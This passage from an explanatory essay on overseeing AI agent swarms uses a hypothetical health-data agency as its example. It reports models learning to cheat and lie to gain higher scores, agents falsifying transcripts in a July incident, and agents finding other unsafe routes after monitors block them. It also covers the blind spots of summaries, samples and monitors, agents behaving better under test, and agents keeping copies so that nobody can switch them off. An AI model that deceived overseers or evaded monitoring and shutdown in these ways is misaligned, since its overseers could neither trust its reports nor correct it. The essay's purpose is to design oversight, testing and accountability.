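According to the host's introduction to the lectures, Christiano worries that training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, a written mandate offers limited protection, because a capable swarm might break it and hide the evidence. Restricted accounts would still limit the damage but would not make the underlying model safer.

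Some writers think the word "swarm" misleads people. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes an agent as a program that repeatedly prompts a language model. On this view, a group of agents is a way of organising prompts, and calling it a civilisation is an exaggeration. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, object to the phrase "going rogue" but accept that the systems pose risks. By contrast, Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, suggests that the agents may be forming tribes, which he considers a new problem for governance.

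The comparison with insects can also suggest that a swarm has one mind. AI safety researcher David Krueger, who compared a swarm to a bee colony, told CBS News that this may be a good way to see the colony. Baronchelli argues in *AI: the swarm is here* that agents can remember, learn and solve problems together without a shared consciousness or a commander who understands the whole operation. If the health agency stops one leading agent, the rest may therefore continue.

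Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes widely differing readings of the July incident. Some people see an early machine civilisation, while security sceptics see badly isolated software with too many privileges. Both readings are reasons to restrict what agents can access, but they differ on whether those restrictions will be enough as models improve, which one incident cannot settle.

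### Who can read 2.7 million messages?

At one message a minute, a person would need 45,000 hours, or more than 22 working years, to read the messages from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. About 510 people would have had to read without a break to keep up with the agents during the 88-hour run. The messages were only a small part of what the agents wrote.

The investigators of the July incident had a smaller version of this problem. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts to examine. One person reading a message or file every minute would have needed 29 working weeks to get through those alone. METR reports that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", and estimates that they used about $400,000 of computing credits.

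People who supervise a large swarm therefore have to rely on summaries, samples and automated monitors, all of which can miss a serious departure from the mandate.

| Method | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Summaries | Details that the summarising model considers unimportant. "Checked the counts against other sources" could mean that an agent opened patient records |
| Random samples | Rare events. If 27 of the 2.7 million messages reveal a violation, a sample of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one |
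| Automated monitors | Violations spread over many harmless-looking steps, and mistakes that the monitor shares with the agents |

Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of those 27 messages and flags one harmless message in 1,000. It would flag about 24 real violations and 2,700 harmless messages, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be real. A person who spends five minutes on each flag would need about 227 hours to check them all, and may well dismiss a real violation after dismissing 200 false alarms.

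Blocking unsafe actions does not guarantee a good result. In one study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handled transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Only one study has measured this effect, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main findings their lowest rating for certainty. Still, the result suggests that the health agency should record how often its swarm tries a blocked action, since an agent that tries to open patient records ten times may be looking for another way in.

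Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, concludes that large swarms should be illegal because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND told CBS News that swarms can already do more than people are able to monitor. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, was more confident that people could keep control through regulation and limits on access.

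The number of agents is a poor measure of a swarm's danger, though Davenport is right that nobody can follow every step of a large one. A hundred agents that can only propose corrections may be safer than five that can overwrite the live database. It also matters whether someone can check the result without reading the agents' messages, as with a formal proof. The health agency can check proposed corrections this way, but not side effects such as a copy of patient data that an agent saved somewhere else.

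### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend tests that gradually increase how much harm a failure could do. They suggest combining simulations, data from real use, comparisons with a baseline, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. The agency could test its swarm in four stages.

| Stage | What the swarm can do | What would justify moving on |
|---|---|---|
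| Simulation | Work on an isolated copy of the database with invented patients and planted errors | It finds most of the errors and stays within its permissions, even when testers tempt it to leave them |
| Shadow use | Read real counts, while staff correct the database as usual | Its proposals are at least as accurate as the staff's corrections |
| Limited use | Propose corrections for one region, with a person approving each one | Few proposals are wrong, and none would have misled a decision |
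| Wider use | Cover every region, with software applying only the simplest corrections | Regular checks find no new kinds of error |

The agency should also increase the number of agents in stages. If each worker has a 1% chance of not receiving the ban on patient records, a trial with ten workers has about a 10% chance of exposing the problem, but the problem will probably occur in a run with 100. Reid and colleagues list other failures that can depend on the group, such as errors that spread between agents, false agreement, and copies of a model that all fail on the same input.

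The guide focuses more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones. Staged testing works less well if agents can tell a simulation from real use and behave better in the simulation. The guide also does not say how bad a failure would have to be to stop a project, because that depends on the organisation. An error in a ten-year-old count may matter only to historians, while the same error in this week's count could send vaccines to the wrong city.

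### Identifiers, logs and undoing mistakes

When a correction turns out to be wrong, the agency needs to know which agent proposed it and on whose instructions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every running copy of an agent its own identifier. If a copy creates other agents, their identifiers would lead back to it. Existing login systems can show which account used a service, but they don't connect one agent's activity across several services or link the agent to those it created.

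Chan and colleagues also propose linking agents to a person or company, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep that person or company's name private and reveal it only to someone with a good reason to ask, such as a legal claim. This would help the owner of a medical database that receives a million requests from an unknown swarm.

A useful log entry for the health agency might record that agent 37, created by agent 4, proposed changing 1,200 to 120 based on a specific hospital report, and that an official approved the change at 2:15 p.m. The entry should keep the old figure so that staff can restore it. Chan and colleagues call such a reversal a rollback. A rollback can repair the database, but it can't undo a decision that someone has already made using the wrong figure.

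The agents must not be able to change the log. In the July incident, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A separate system should record each action as it happens, and agents should not have permission to write to it.

Identifiers and logs create their own risks. A log of health data may contain details the agency has a duty to protect, and attackers could use identifiers to pick out valuable targets. Safety certificates for agents can also mislead. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than others.

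An agency can start using human review and rollbacks on its own, since they work even if no one else adopts them. Identifiers are useful to outsiders only if other services recognise them. The agency should also report serious incidents to people outside the organisation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst, or at least review the investigations.

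### Who is liable?

AI agents are not legal persons, so a court cannot order one to pay damages. For now, courts look for a responsible person or organisation instead. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, warned that agents outside the law could cause economic havoc.

An article on Currier's ethics blog mentions an early dispute of this kind. In November 2022, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly offered a customer a discounted fare after a death in the family. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling was on a small claim and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would also apply to an organisation that blames its swarm.

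California has since written a similar principle into law. Since January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

The European Union's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product, so someone injured by a defective program can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects many volunteers who publish tools for public use.

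Some cases are still difficult under these rules. Suppose the swarm wrongly lowers a measles count, the agency sends vaccines elsewhere, and a child becomes seriously ill. The agency chose to use the swarm, a contractor set it up, an AI company trained the model, and an official approved the change. To win compensation, the child's family would have to show that the wrong figure contributed to the illness, and often that someone had been careless. Some countries also give public bodies special protection from such claims. The mandate, test results and log would be important evidence, and could help an official show that they had followed the rules.

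Liability also does little good if the responsible party cannot pay. A charity with $20,000 in the bank could run a swarm that causes millions of dollars of damage. Insurance would help, and an insurer might ask to see the swarm's mandate and log before offering coverage.

No existing rule deals well with an agent that has no owner. *On the Loose*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that people could still have shut down the agents in the July incident by cutting off the computers they ran on. It predicts that some future agents will pay for their own computing and keep copies in several places, so that nobody can easily switch them off or find someone to sue.

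### Who chooses the task, and who pays?

A mandate also doesn't settle whether the swarm should be correcting infection counts rather than looking for software flaws or proving theorems. At present, whoever pays usually decides. The Navier–Stokes run cost OpenAI millions of dollars and, according to Quanta Magazine, used a model that the public could not use. A university with the same idea therefore could not have made the same attempt, even with the money.

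Company-funded work can benefit everyone, but a public agency that accepts a free swarm run may depend on the company to choose the problem, supply the model and keep the logs. If the company later withdraws the model, the agency cannot repeat the work. Before the run starts, the agency could ask for a copy of the logs and permission to publish failures as well as successes.

Public money could pay for a wider range of tasks. A fund of $5 million could buy one very large run or 1,000 runs at $5,000 each. The small runs would suit databases, free software and screening for medical reviews, where the work divides into separate items. The fund would need to reserve some money for people to check the results. Using teams of small open models would also leave the public body less dependent on one company. In Wang and colleagues' tests, such teams sometimes beat a frontier model at the same cost.

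The way a fund measures success can decide who benefits. Suppose a correction costs $1 at a city hospital that sends tidy electronic reports and $10 at a rural clinic that sends scanned forms. A swarm told to make as many corrections as possible for $2,000 would spend everything on the city hospitals. The database would become more accurate overall, while its figures for rural patients stayed as bad as before. If the agency wants reliable figures for every region, it has to say so in the mandate and accept fewer corrections.

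Experts can estimate what each option would achieve, but they have no special authority to decide whose health data matters most. A public body could ask people what they want, although agents can distort their answers.

### Swarms that imitate public opinion

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that the coordination that makes a swarm useful can also let it fake public support. One operator could run thousands of invented people, each with its own memory, history and writing style. The agents could share a goal, vary their arguments for different communities, and keep whatever works best.

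Suppose 10,000 people respond to an online consultation on a new health database, and 30% support it. If a company that would profit from the database adds 10,000 invented supporters, apparent support rises to 65%. People who see that figure may change their minds because they take it as evidence of what others think. Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus. It resembles the problem of correlated votes among agents.

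Evidence that such campaigns change elections is still limited. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. However, people ran that operation, and Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to remove many of its limits on cost and speed, though they present the harm to democracy as possible rather than certain. Automated accounts are already common. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst cite a 2025 analysis estimating that about one in five accounts or posts in online conversations about major events were automated. They also mention that the US Department of Justice said in 2024 it had disrupted a Russian-linked network of 968 X accounts that impersonated Americans.

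Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination rather than judge whether each post is true. That way, no official decides what people may say. But a real protest can also look coordinated, since it can produce thousands of similar posts in an hour, and attackers can train their agents to imitate that pattern.

Requiring proof that each user is human would make fake crowds more expensive. But millions of people have no suitable identification, criminals can take over verified accounts, and revealing their identities may endanger dissidents. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously. They also propose a network of researchers and civil society groups to share evidence about influence campaigns.

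Well-meaning swarms would probably be a poor defence against malicious ones. Honest operators cannot use impersonation or deception, which help malicious swarms succeed, and a flood of automated messages could drown out human voices even if the messages were true. Governments might also use defensive swarms against their critics. Schroeder and colleagues would allow defensive agents only where someone has confirmed manipulation, with clear labels and independent oversight. They see more promise in agents that openly help people take part, for example by overcoming a language barrier. The mandate of any public-good swarm that contacts people should therefore forbid its agents from posing as human.

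The health agency could invite a random sample of residents to its own consultation instead of counting whoever responds online. If the agency drew the sample from an accurate population register, an operator could not add 10,000 invented people to it. Some residents would decline to take part. Others might ask an agent to write their answers, which the agency could limit by holding part of the discussion in person.
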